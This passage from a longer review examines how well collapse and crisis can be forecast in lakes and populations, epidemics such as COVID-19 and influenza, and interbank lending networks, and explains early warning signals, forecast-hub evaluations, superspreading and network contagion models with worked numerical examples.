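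This is good evidence that the signals exist. But Carpenter and colleagues wrote that they had created ideal conditions, with slow change, very frequent measurements and a second lake exposed to the same weather. The signals also appeared after the food web had begun to reorganize, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could still have reversed the change.

Most other evidence came from historical records of systems that had already collapsed or changed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why such evidence is misleading. They simulated 1,000 populations that die out once they fall below a certain size, and kept all conditions constant so that no tipping point was approaching. Still, 266 collapsed by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common among those 266 than in the full set. A population that dies out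 by chance has to fall quickly through a run of bad luck. Several low values in a row raise the autocorrelation, and their distance from the average raises the variance.

Even if ecologists find a signal before most known collapses, most signals may not precede a collapse. Treating these as the same is similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a matching person is innocent. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes a lake whose sediments record flickering between clear and turbid conditions years before it turned turbid for good, and calls this a robust warning. One lake that turned turbid can't show that flickering is a reliable warning, because the comparison leaves out lakes that flickered and stayed clear.

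### Tests that include the survivors

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, made the missing comparison using plankton records from nine lakes. They compared 44 series that were heading for a critical transition (a sudden shift past a tipping point that is hard to reverse) with 242 that were not. The best method, which combined the records of several kinds of plankton, classified 59 per cent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data. Both uncertainty ranges included 50 per cent, the success rate of a coin toss. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the data processing that worked best on the lakes with transitions, which should have raised the methods' accuracy.

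A machine-learning model called EWSNet detected 92 per cent of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but it also gave false warnings for 80 per cent of those that were not. The detection rate alone would therefore have been misleading. A version trained on rescaled data gave false warnings for only 23 per cent of the series without a transition, but it missed 88 per cent of the transitions.

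The signals are unreliable partly because many sudden changes don't involve critical slowing down. O'Brien and colleagues looked separately at the plant and animal plankton of each lake and found a critical transition in only 4 of the 18 cases. The two groups could change in different ways in the same lake. On land, *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) reports that common indicators are also poor at predicting forest die-offs.

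In the newest test, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten honeybee hives in northern Italy, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Each indicator's score is the chance that it is stronger in a randomly chosen collapsing hive than in a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With temperatures recorded every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. The decline in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66.

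With only five hives in each group, guessing alone would typically produce scores between about 0.3 and 0.7, so none of these results is clearly different from chance. The accompanying simulation is more informative, because Proverbio and colleagues used a model of a colony that does approach a tipping point. The signals still took about 1,600 days of records to become statistically significant, and one year of records gave no lasting signal, however frequent the measurements. Mites can kill a colony within one or two years, so it could die before the signals became significant.

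Even with a fairly accurate warning signal, an ecologist needs to know the base rate of collapse to estimate the chance that a population will collapse. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that, in experimental populations, one choice of alarm threshold detected up to 65 per cent of collapses with about 10 per cent false positives. Suppose an ecologist applies a test with those rates to 1,000 populations. If 10 of them are heading for collapse, the test raises about 6 or 7 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so an alarm means about a 6 per cent chance of collapse. If 200 are heading for collapse, the same alarm means about a 62 per cent chance. A record of collapses alone doesn't give the base rate, because it leaves out the populations that didn't collapse.

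Boettiger and Hastings could give a probability for their simulated population, about 27 per cent over the simulated period, because they had 1,000 copies that followed the same rules. Ecologists can't calculate a probability this way for a real lake, since they have only one copy to observe.

### Forecasts with and without the right model

Many decisions depend on next month's population, not on whether it will ever collapse. For these forecasts, methods that use only the past record can outperform even a correct mechanistic model, which describes how births, deaths and feeding change the population. A typical method searches the record for earlier stretches that resemble the present and predicts whatever followed them. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) generated data from known population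 models, added noise, and then fitted to each dataset the model that had produced it. The fitted models' forecasts were worse than those of methods that used only the past record.

One of the models was the logistic map, in which next year's population is

Nₜ₊₁ = r·Nₜ(1 − Nₜ/K)

Here r is the growth rate and K sets the scale. For most values of r above about 3.57, the population is chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting values grow until the two paths are unrelated. Perretti and colleagues' fitting procedure often settled on parameter values far from the true ones.

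Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, attributed the failure to how the model was fitted. A chaotic model with the correct r soon drifts away from the recorded path, even if it started almost exactly right. Forecast and outcome then vary independently, each with variance σ², so the difference between them has variance 2σ² and a typical size of √2σ. Always predicting the average would give a typical error of only σ. Over a long record, the fitting procedure therefore selects a wrong value of r that keeps the modeled population steady.

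Hartig and Dormann split the 50 data points into ten segments of five and fitted each segment with its own starting value, so the paths had no time to drift apart. The estimates of r became nearly unbiased, and the short-term forecasts were better than the model-free results Perretti and colleagues had published. They tested only the logistic map, but expected this method to work on the other models.

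Perretti, Munch and Sugihara replied in *The "true model" myth* (2013) that ecologists never have the true model. They generated data from a variant of the logistic map in which Nₜ/K is raised to the fourth power, then fitted the ordinary logistic map to the data using Hartig and Dormann's repaired method. The fitted model often indicated a stable population when the real dynamics were chaotic, and the method's diagnostic checks did not reveal the problem. The model-free forecasts were more accurate.

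Hartig and Dormann seem right that a correct model forecasts best at short range if it is fitted with a suitable method. Perretti and colleagues' answer is closer to what working ecologists face, but a fourth power is a large departure from the logistic map, and a better approximation might have forecast well.

Model-free methods need a past that resembles the present, and this weakness matters more for rare disasters. If a record contains no collapse, these methods have no earlier period leading up to one to compare with the present. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) explains that they become inaccurate when data are sparse, and that they need more data for systems with more dimensions. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* notes that models of the underlying process may do better under new conditions, although for some wild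 animals the latest count was the most accurate forecast.

Accurate forecasts may also lead to bad decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) compares two models for setting fishing quotas in a simulation. One model predicted fish stocks clearly better, but quotas based on it left substantially fewer fish. A manager using that model would have had little reason to suspect it, because stocks and harvests kept matching its predictions.

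### Forecasts made in advance

In the largest recent test, teams submitted forecasts before anyone had made the measurements. Olsson, Carey and colleagues analysed a year of these forecasts for seven American lakes in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (2025). Each forecast gave a range of uncertainty for water temperature or dissolved oxygen 1 to 30 days ahead, and the researchers compared the models with simple baselines.

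Only 10 of 29 temperature models and 6 of 15 oxygen models beat the baselines. For temperature, the advantage shrank as the forecasts reached further ahead. Models of the physical process generally did well, as did models that used air temperature, probably because they could draw on weather forecasts. The best models beat the baselines by the most at lakes where conditions differed most from past years, since a baseline built on past years does badly there. These forecasts give probabilities that later measurements can check, but water temperature is about the easiest thing to forecast in a lake, because it depends mainly on the weather and much less on interactions between species.

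Species are harder to forecast. *Beyond single-species models* tested forecasts for a rodent community, using weather and vegetation measurements that a forecaster wouldn't have had in advance. A model that included interactions between species beat a simpler one in most tests. But it did slightly worse than the simpler model when its data ended just before a drought reorganized the community, which is when a manager would most have needed the forecast.

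## What can epidemiologists forecast, and how far ahead?

Epidemiologists have tested their forecasts on a much larger scale than ecologists have. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes a single American archive that collected forecasts from more than 90 teams during the pandemic. Researchers later compared millions of these forecasts with the recorded cases and deaths. The best forecasts were useful up to a few weeks ahead, but they were often least accurate when an epidemic was speeding up or changing direction. Forecasting epidemics also poses a problem that forecasting lakes doesn't, because people can change their behavior in response to a forecast.

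### The SIR model

The simplest standard model of an epidemic divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and epidemiologists call it the SIR model after the initials. Let N be the size of the population, S the number of susceptible people and I the number of infected people. An infected person passes on the disease β times a day while everyone else is susceptible, and has a daily chance γ of recovering. Then

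dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so each early case infects β/γ other people, which is the reproduction number, R. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, an infection lasts ten days, R is 3, and the number of infected people doubles about every three and a half days. As people recover and become immune, each case infects fewer others. Once two thirds of the population are no longer susceptible, each case infects only one other person on average, and the epidemic starts to shrink. An R of 1 is a threshold, like May's for food webs.

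Even if these equations were exactly right, forecasts would quickly become less accurate further into the future. In the example, infections grow at a rate of β − γ, or 0.2 per day. If a forecaster estimates 0.22 instead, the forecast will be 15 per cent too high after one week and 75 per cent too high after four.

The equations also treat everyone as average. Each infected person is equally infectious and equally likely to meet anyone else.

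### What the average hides

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, 2005) shows how misleading R, the average number of people each case infects, can be. It models this number across cases as a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R + R²/k. When the dispersion parameter k is small, a few people cause most infections. The paper estimates k at 0.16 for the 2003 SARS outbreak.

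Suppose one infected person arrives in a new city, and let q be the probability that the resulting outbreak dies out by itself. If that person infects j others, all j chains of infection have to die out, which has probability qʲ if the chains are independent. Averaging qʲ over the distribution gives

q = (1 + R(1−q)/k)^(−k)

The probability that an outbreak dies out is the smallest q that satisfies the equation. When R is 3 and k is 1, for example, the equation becomes 3q² − 4q + 1 = 0, which has the solutions 1/3 and 1, so the outbreak dies out a third of the time. The table shows how this probability changes with k when R stays at 3.

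| How cases differ | Cases that infect nobody | Outbreaks that die out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally infectious | 5% | 6% |
| k = 1 | 25% | 33% |
| k = 0.16 | 62% | 76% |

An R of 3 is consistent with either a 94 per cent or a 24 per cent chance that a single imported case starts an epidemic. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also found that when individuals vary more in how many people they infect, the outbreaks that survive grow more explosively.

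Epidemiologists can estimate this risk, which the average does not show, once they have measured how much individuals differ in how many people they infect. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1, so roughly 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of infections. With an R of 2.5, the equation then gives an 86 per cent chance that an outbreak from one imported case dies out. The chance that the outbreaks from ten separate imported cases all die out is 0.86 to the power of 10, or about 22 per cent.

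These figures are only as accurate as the measurement of k. The same estimate had an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.2, which puts the chance of dying out between 76 and 93 per cent. A systematic review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found published values of k from 0.01 to 0.72. With an R of 2.5, those values would put the chance of dying out between 47 and 98 per cent.

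The calculation gives a full probability because it treats an early outbreak as disorganized complexity, with independent chains and fixed values of R and k. Later on, two diseases with the same R and k can take different courses, depending on why some people infect so many others. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* explains that people who spread a disease because they meet many others also tend to catch it early, so an epidemic can run out of them and slow down. People who spread it because they are biologically more infectious aren't especially likely to catch it early, and their influence may last throughout the outbreak.

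### From one week to twenty

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, began collecting forecasts in April 2020. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, examined 28 models that forecast weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Each forecast gave a set of ranges, such as one that should contain the true number 95 per cent of the time. The researchers scored the forecasts with a measure of error that penalizes wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. They compared each model with a baseline forecast that deaths in each coming week would equal last week's.

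Across the teams that covered all 50 states, the error was about 76 per cent higher at four weeks ahead than at one. Only two teams forecast every state 20 weeks ahead, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Accuracy did not clearly differ between 8 and 20 weeks ahead, which suggests that forecasts had lost most of their accuracy by the eighth week.

Compared with the baseline, though, the models did better at longer range. Eleven had a lower average error than the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks. The baseline for deaths assumes that nothing will change, but a lot usually changes over four weeks of an epidemic. The lake temperature forecasts, by contrast, did worse against their baseline at longer range.

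Forecasters struggled most when trends changed direction. Their models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. At long range, the largest increase in error came from predicting too few, because the models didn't allow enough for new waves. Human judgement didn't prevent such errors in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, where both the human forecasters and a combination of models overshot the July 2021 peak in British cases, and their forecasts remained far too high for the next three weeks.

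Deaths are also relatively easy to forecast because they follow reported cases by several weeks. Cases have no such clear early signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of cases up to four weeks ahead, and only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. When cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95 per cent ranges contained the true number less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In most places, the reported numbers fell outside the 95 per cent ranges of the last set it posted, at every forecast length.

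Better methods may improve on this record. In 2026, *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* tested eight models trained on simulated outbreaks. All eight beat the baseline over the same period, and four also scored better than the Hub's combined forecast. But these models used corrected data that the original teams didn't have, and their designers already knew how the pandemic had gone.

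### Combining models

The Hub also published an ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts each week. Its forecasts of deaths had 39 per cent less error than the baseline, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the true number 90 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the worst single model.

The ensemble gave the single best forecast less often than any other model, but more than three quarters of its forecasts ranked in the top half. Its advantage over the best individual models was tiny. One of those models, from the University of Massachusetts, had 37 per cent less error than the baseline. The ensemble's main benefit was that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best.

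As with correlated agents, combining models can't remove an error they share. In early December 2020, 15 of the 26 other models forecast deaths four weeks ahead better than the ensemble did. Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes in some fast-moving waves.

Influenza forecasts since the pandemic have had a similar record. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead over three American flu seasons. The CDC's ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, had 26 to 44 per cent less error than the baseline for national admissions, depending on the season. Its 95 per cent ranges contained 81 to 92 per cent of outcomes.

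The researchers also tried giving more weight to models that had recently done well. In each season, at least one weighted ensemble beat the simple median, but no single weighting method did so consistently. A median weighted by the models' performance over the previous six weeks did better than the simple median in the first two seasons but worse in the third, when admissions changed quickly and peaked several times. For national forecasts in 2022–23, two weighted-mean ensembles had about three and a half times the error of the simple median, probably because one extreme forecast can move a mean much further than a median.

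How much an ensemble helps depends on the disease. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* that the official two-week ensemble was on average 58 per cent better than its individual models at forecasting influenza admissions, but only 2 per cent better for COVID-19. Some models joined or left the ensemble during the winter, so these figures don't compare every model over the same weeks.

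Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also be a sign that its forecast is unreliable. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, ran 14 forecasting models on 324 simulated outbreaks and found that the ensemble's error tended to be larger when the models' forecasts were further apart. A hospital manager could use this spread to judge a forecast on the day it comes out. Agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is reliable, because models that all assume people will keep behaving as they do now can agree and all be wrong.

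### How far one model's results can spread

A single model can also produce very different results. CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates individual people who meet in homes, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020, its results helped persuade the British government to try to suppress the coronavirus.

The model has 940 input parameters, many of which play no part in simulating COVID-19. In a sensitivity analysis published in 2021, researchers examined 60 of them and narrowed them to the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In the scenario with stricter controls, the inputs typically varied by about 20 per cent of their average values, while predicted deaths varied by about 61 per cent. The model therefore magnified the uncertainty roughly threefold in that scenario,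 and twofold in the one with looser controls.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. These were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how well social distancing worked, and how long it took to begin isolating cases. The last two describe control measures and how people respond to them, which are harder to measure in advance than the biology of a virus.

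The original report had given 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the 3,000 runs was almost twice that, and a few runs reached five or six times as many. Even this wide distribution was too low for the number of people who died in Britain, and the looser scenario didn't match the record well either. The ranges covered only part of the uncertainty, because varying the inputs left unchanged the model's structure and two assumptions that defined each scenario: the value of R and the number of intensive-care cases that would start or end a lockdown.

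The original report mainly concluded that Britain would have to combine several measures and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It didn't claim to forecast the death toll months ahead. Its main conclusions compare policies, so they can be right even when every predicted death toll is wrong.

### When the assumptions don't come true

A conditional projection can miss because of wrong assumptions or a wrong model. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, had to separate these two kinds of error. In nearly every round, its organizers created four scenarios by combining low and high values of two uncertain conditions, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

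Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first checked the scenarios' assumptions. Where there was enough data to check, the true value fell between the low and high assumptions in 14 of 19 cases. But new variants that the scenarios hadn't anticipated disrupted 7 of the 14 published rounds. These variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection, with a median of 16 weeks. The Hub never released another round because Omicron arrived so soon after it.

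To judge the models, the researchers discarded every week after an unexpected variant came to cause at least half of infections. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened. For example, if two scenarios assumed 70 per cent vaccination, two assumed 80 per cent, and actual uptake was 78 per cent, they would compare only the 80 per cent scenarios with the record. These two steps left about 31 per cent of all combinations of scenario and week.

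In those weeks, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained 79 per cent of outcomes for cases, 80 per cent for hospital admissions and 78 per cent for deaths, compared with a median of 40 to 42 per cent for individual models. Outcomes still fell outside the ensemble's ranges about four times as often as they should have.

Part of the improvement came from how the Hub combined the models. Suppose one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and another projects 5,000 to 6,000. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 3,000 to 4,000, which is outside both models' ranges. The Hub averaged the probabilities instead, which in this example would give each range half the weight and keep both in the combined projection. The Hub also left out the most extreme values.

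The researchers chose the relevant scenarios after they knew the outcome. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour the projections over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. They also found that the scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 57 per cent of cases, so projections were sometimes accurate despite less realistic assumptions. A fairer test would be to rerun the same models with the true vaccination rates and variants. If a scenario never comes close to happening, whether it concerns a virus or the misuse of AI, researchers can't test its projection against the record at all.

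The projections had 39 to 58 per cent less error than a baseline that assumed no change. They did worse overall than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. They were also poor at warning of new waves, and when cases, admissions or deaths rose, the ensemble had projected a rise only 24 per cent of the time.

Later projections had similar trouble with timing. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) looked back at scenarios that ranged from 31 per cent fewer hospital admissions than the previous season to 55 per cent more. The projections captured the combined winter peak of the three diseases but missed the separate waves of COVID-19.

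A health agency can still use such projections to compare decisions. The Hub's results informed the 2022 US recommendation of updated boosters for a wide range of ages. The agency needed to know how outcomes would differ with and without a wide booster campaign, and an error that affects both scenarios equally doesn't change that difference. The comparison is more reliable when several models rank the options in the same order.

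### Forecasts that change behaviour

The Forecast Hub asked teams to allow for all possible future changes, including changes in policy and behaviour. Most teams instead assumed a particular course for policy and behaviour, often without saying so. Only 7 of the 28 models for deaths explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Of the 26 models for cases that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only 3 did.

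People react to an epidemic in ways that alter it. When cases rise, many stay at home, which lowers β and can end a wave long before two thirds of the population are immune. β rises again once cases fall and people relax. Howerton and colleagues list this as one of several likely reasons the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though the range of scenarios included how easily the variant actually spread. The projections did unusually well in the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable, but the researchers aren't certain why.

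People can react to a published forecast in ways that change the outcome. Suppose a region would have 10,000 hospital admissions next month if nobody published a forecast, and that people take enough care to prevent one admission for every two forecast. If the forecaster publishes 10,000, there will be only 5,000 admissions. A forecast of 6,667 would be accurate, because it would prevent about 3,333 admissions, but the forecaster can find that number only by knowing how strongly people will respond. If people prevent just one admission for every five forecast, publishing 6,667 will lead to about 8,667 admissions, 30 per cent more than forecast.

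More data on the virus wouldn't solve this problem, because forecasters still wouldn't know how the public will respond, and that response can change from one wave to the next as people grow tired or lose trust. Under the test used to sort questions about AI agents, forecasting admissions becomes a problem of organized complexity when changing what people read changes the number of admissions. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback as a challenge for forecasters but don't measure its size. Measuring it would require comparing similar places where people did and didn't see a forecast.

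The feedback also makes accuracy an imperfect measure of a forecast's value. If a forecast of 10,000 hospital admissions leads people to be more careful and only 5,000 are admitted, the forecast scores poorly, although it may have prevented the other 5,000 admissions.

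## Can the probability of a financial system's collapse be calculated?

Banks lend to one another under written contracts that specify the lender, borrower, amount and repayment date, so a financial regulator can find out more about the links in a system than an ecologist or an epidemiologist can. Someone who knew every contract, and how likely each bank was to lose money on its other investments, could in principle calculate the probability that the whole system fails. Researchers have built models that allow this calculation, many of them since the 2007–2008 crisis, but the results depend heavily on details that nobody knows precisely for real banks.

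### How one failure spreads

*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) applied ideas from food webs and epidemics to banking. Andrew Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and Robert May had derived the stability threshold for random communities of species. In their model, a bank owns loans to other banks and external assets, such as mortgages and shares. It owes money to depositors and other banks, and it fails when it owes more than it owns. In the simplest version, all banks are the same size and have the same number of lenders.

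Suppose each bank has external assets of 80 and has lent 20 to other banks. It owes 76 to depositors and 20 to other banks, which leaves a net worth of 4. A shock then destroys a quarter of one bank's external assets. The bank loses 20, its net worth absorbs 4, and the banks that lent to it lose the other 16, assuming depositors are repaid first. Split equally, that loss would be 1.6 each for ten lenders, which they would survive, but 8 each for two lenders, which would make both fail.

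The two failed lenders each absorb a loss of 4 and pass the other 4 on to their own two lenders. Each of those lenders loses 2, which is not enough to make it fail. Loan losses weaken as they spread because each failed bank divides its losses among several others. Having more lenders per bank makes another round of failures less likely, but more banks fail if one happens.

Losses from falling asset prices don't shrink as they spread. A failing bank may have to sell its assets in a hurry, which lowers their price for every other bank that holds them, and the price falls further as more banks fail. Suppose that each failure takes 1 per cent off the price of external assets. Loan losses alone would cause only three failures, but by then the fall in prices has cost every surviving bank 2.4. The banks that also lost 2 on loans have now lost 4.4, more than their net worth of 4, so they fail too.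 If there are four of them, that makes seven failures and a price fall of 7 per cent, which costs each remaining bank 5.6, so they all fail.

Hoarding of funds can also spread from bank to bank without weakening. A bank worried about its own cash calls in its loans to other banks or renews them for shorter periods. Those banks are then short of cash and do the same to their borrowers. Haldane and May thought falling asset prices were almost surely more important than loan losses, and noted that many people considered hoarding the most important feature of the crisis.

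The model gives a threshold for loan losses. In the example with two lenders, the first failure causes no other bank to fail if every bank's net worth is above 20/3, or about 6.7. The model doesn't give the probability of a crisis because it doesn't include how often a shock of that size happens.

### Safer banks in a riskier system

Haldane and May used another small model to show that a system can become more dangerous as each bank in it becomes safer. Suppose there are five banks and five independent assets. Each asset has a 1 per cent chance of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, each bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail together is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

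Now suppose every bank spreads its money equally across all five assets. The banks are identical, so they all survive or all fail. With N banks and a failure chance of e for each asset, Haldane and May give the probability as

Nᴺ·eᴺ/N!

They don't derive the formula, but it follows if each asset is equally likely to end up worth any amount between nothing and its full value, and a bank fails when its holdings are worth less than 1 per cent of their full value. A bank with all five assets then fails only if their five values, as fractions of full value, add up to less than 0.05. That probability is 0.05⁵/5!, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. Each bank is nearly four million times less likely to fail than before, but all five are 26 times as likely to collapse together.

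The figure of 26 depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that each asset either keeps its full value or, with a 1 per cent chance, becomes worthless, and that a bank holding all five can survive losing one but not two. The probability that at least two assets fail is about 1 in 1,000. Each bank is then only ten times safer than if it held one separate asset, while the banks are almost ten million times more likely to all fail together.

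The ranking is the same either way. Whenever all five assets have fallen far enough to ruin banks that each hold only one, an equal mixture of them has also fallen far enough to ruin a bank that holds it. Banks that all hold this mixture are therefore at least as likely to fail together, whatever the probabilities are and even if the assets are correlated. A regulator can be confident about which arrangement is more prone to total collapse without knowing whether the difference is a factor of 26 or ten million.

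Capital rules at the time aimed to give each bank the same small probability of failure, such as 0.1 per cent. For ten banks that exactly meet this target, the probability that all fail is 10⁻³⁰ if they are independent and 10⁻³ if they are identical. Haldane and May wanted regulators to set higher requirements for the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the system, and to encourage banks to differ. Before the crisis, banks had bought similar assets and managed them with the same kind of risk model. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, likewise argues that standard risk-management tools can increase systemic risk because they don't account for how institutions interact.

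### Johnson's objection

Haldane and May also used a model of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Standard methods for pricing derivatives assume that trading them does not affect the market, but this model, by Caccioli, Marsili and Vivo (2009), dropped that assumption. The supply of each derivative stayed steady until the number of different derivatives passed a critical level. Near that level, a tiny change in the premium that banks demanded for taking risks could produce a large change in trading. The instability disappeared when the modellers treated fluctuations in the supplies of different derivatives as uncorrelated.

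In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* (2011), the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on models like this. He compared them to a paper plane, which can show how real planes fly but which nobody would board if it were enlarged to the size of an airliner. He argued that a tiny change in such a model's assumptions can turn a stable result into an unstable one, and that policymakers need "a quantified health warning" based on tests against financial data. The derivatives model illustrates this sensitivity, since the disappearance of its instability depended on a single assumption about correlation. Banks and their links can also change within seconds, while most models of food webs and epidemics keep the links fixed.

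Haldane and May had already called their models "deliberately oversimplified" and the policy lessons tentative. They said their purpose was to understand more clearly how an initial failure can spread. The economist Thomas Lux supported them in a companion piece to Johnson's. He argued that economists had neglected interactions by modelling a single representative bank or investor, and that researchers in other sciences already knew which network structures were fragile. He also agreed that researchers urgently needed data on how banks were connected.

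The defence works for claims about mechanisms, but Haldane and May also claimed potentially far-reaching implications for policy, and some of these are much better supported than others. More net worth helps a bank absorb losses on its loans and other assets, whatever the details of the network. Advice about links is less well supported. In the example above, having ten lenders instead of two stopped the failures, but *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding links can also make a system less stable, because more links create closed loops of lending in which losses can return to the bank where they started and grow.

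### How small errors become large ones

*The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (2016), by Battiston, May, Stiglitz and colleagues, calculates a probability of collapse, which Haldane and May's loan model does not. In the 2016 model, banks first choose their investments and their loans to one another. Random shocks then change the value of their external assets. A bank defaults if its net worth becomes negative, and its lenders recover only a fraction R (the recovery rate) of what it owes them.

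Let ε be a bank's external assets and β its loans to other banks, both as multiples of its initial net worth, and let d be the share of those loans whose borrowers have defaulted. The external assets earn an average return μ, and a random shock u, scaled by σ, is added to it. The bank's net worth, which starts at 1, becomes

1 + ε(μ + σu) − βd(1 − R)

The last term is the loss on loans. A bank whose borrowers have all defaulted cannot survive as large a loss on its own investments.

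An example with three banks shows how this affects the probability. Each has a net worth of £10 billion and external assets that may gain or lose up to £12.5 billion, with every amount in that range equally likely. If a bank's borrowers repay in full, it fails only if its external assets lose more than £10 billion, which has a 10 per cent chance. Now suppose the bank has lent a total of £15 billion to other banks. If they default and it recovers half, it loses £7.5 billion on the loans. It then fails if its external assets lose more than £2.5 billion, which has a 40 per cent chance.

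Battiston and colleagues compare three arrangements of three banks. In a star, one bank lends to the other two. In a chain, one lends to a second, which lends to a third. In a ring, the third also lends to the first. If the banks' investments are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 for the star, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 for the chain and 0.4³ for the ring. If the recovery rate is really 40 per cent instead of 50, each 0.4 becomes 0.46.

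| Arrangement | All three fail if lenders recover 50% | All three fail if lenders recover 40% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.4% | 0.46% | 15% |
| Chain | 1.6% | 2.1% | 32% |
| Ring | 6.4% | 9.7% | 52% |

The same mistake about the recovery rate matters more than three times as much in the ring as in the star, because it affects every bank in the ring and the probabilities multiply. In the general formulas, the main term in the sensitivity to the recovery rate is proportional to x for the star, x² for the chain and x³ for the ring. Here x is β/(εσ), a bank's lending to other banks divided by the largest loss that random shocks can cause on its external assets. Battiston treats x above 1 as the realistic case. If x is 3, these powers are 3, 9 and 27.

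Longer chains of lending let the error multiply more times. FINEXUS's *PNAS Publication* (2016), a summary from the team's research centre in Zurich, reports that small errors in most of the model's inputs can easily cause large errors in the probability of systemic default. Errors about who lends to whom can matter even more. In the table, someone who mistook a ring for a star would estimate the probability of collapse at 0.4 per cent when it was 6.4 per cent.

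All of this depends on losses in bankruptcy. If lenders recovered everything, the probability would be 0.1 per cent in all three arrangements. FINEXUS acknowledges that the network would not matter either if everyone could predict those losses exactly. But recovery rates are hardest to predict in a crisis. In 2008, many banks held overvalued mortgage securities, so lenders to a failed bank could not recover much by selling its assets.

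### When the contracts don't settle the answer

In a ring, even someone who knows every contract may not be able to calculate a single probability of collapse. Suppose each of the three banks loses between £2.5 billion and £10 billion on its investments. Each is then solvent if its borrower pays and insolvent if its borrower defaults. All three can therefore survive or all three can fail, given the same contracts and losses.

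The chance that all three banks are in this position is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The table's 6.4 per cent for the ring counts these cases as failures. If the banks survive them, the probability is 3.7 per cent. Which figure applies may depend on whether the banks expect one another to pay. Stiglitz (2017) describes these multiple outcomes and concludes that complexity may leave us unable even to assess whether systemic risk exists. His conclusion is too strong for this example, because 3.7 and 6.4 per cent are usable bounds. The bounds would be much further apart if the banks held the same investments.

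Suppose all three banks have identical investments, so they always gain or lose the same amount. The probability of joint failure then rises to 10 per cent in the star and the chain, and is between 10 and 40 per cent in the ring. For the star, wrongly assuming that the investments are independent makes the estimate 25 times too low, while the mistake about recovery made it only 13 per cent too low. Studying what the banks hold in common would therefore probably improve such an estimate more than refining the recovery rate.

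Real contracts are also partly hidden. Stiglitz points out that when nobody can see a bank's links, others judge it by the average for banks that look similar. Estimating risk from averages can therefore encourage a bank to take on more links, because the added risk isn't measured and doesn't raise what the bank pays to borrow.

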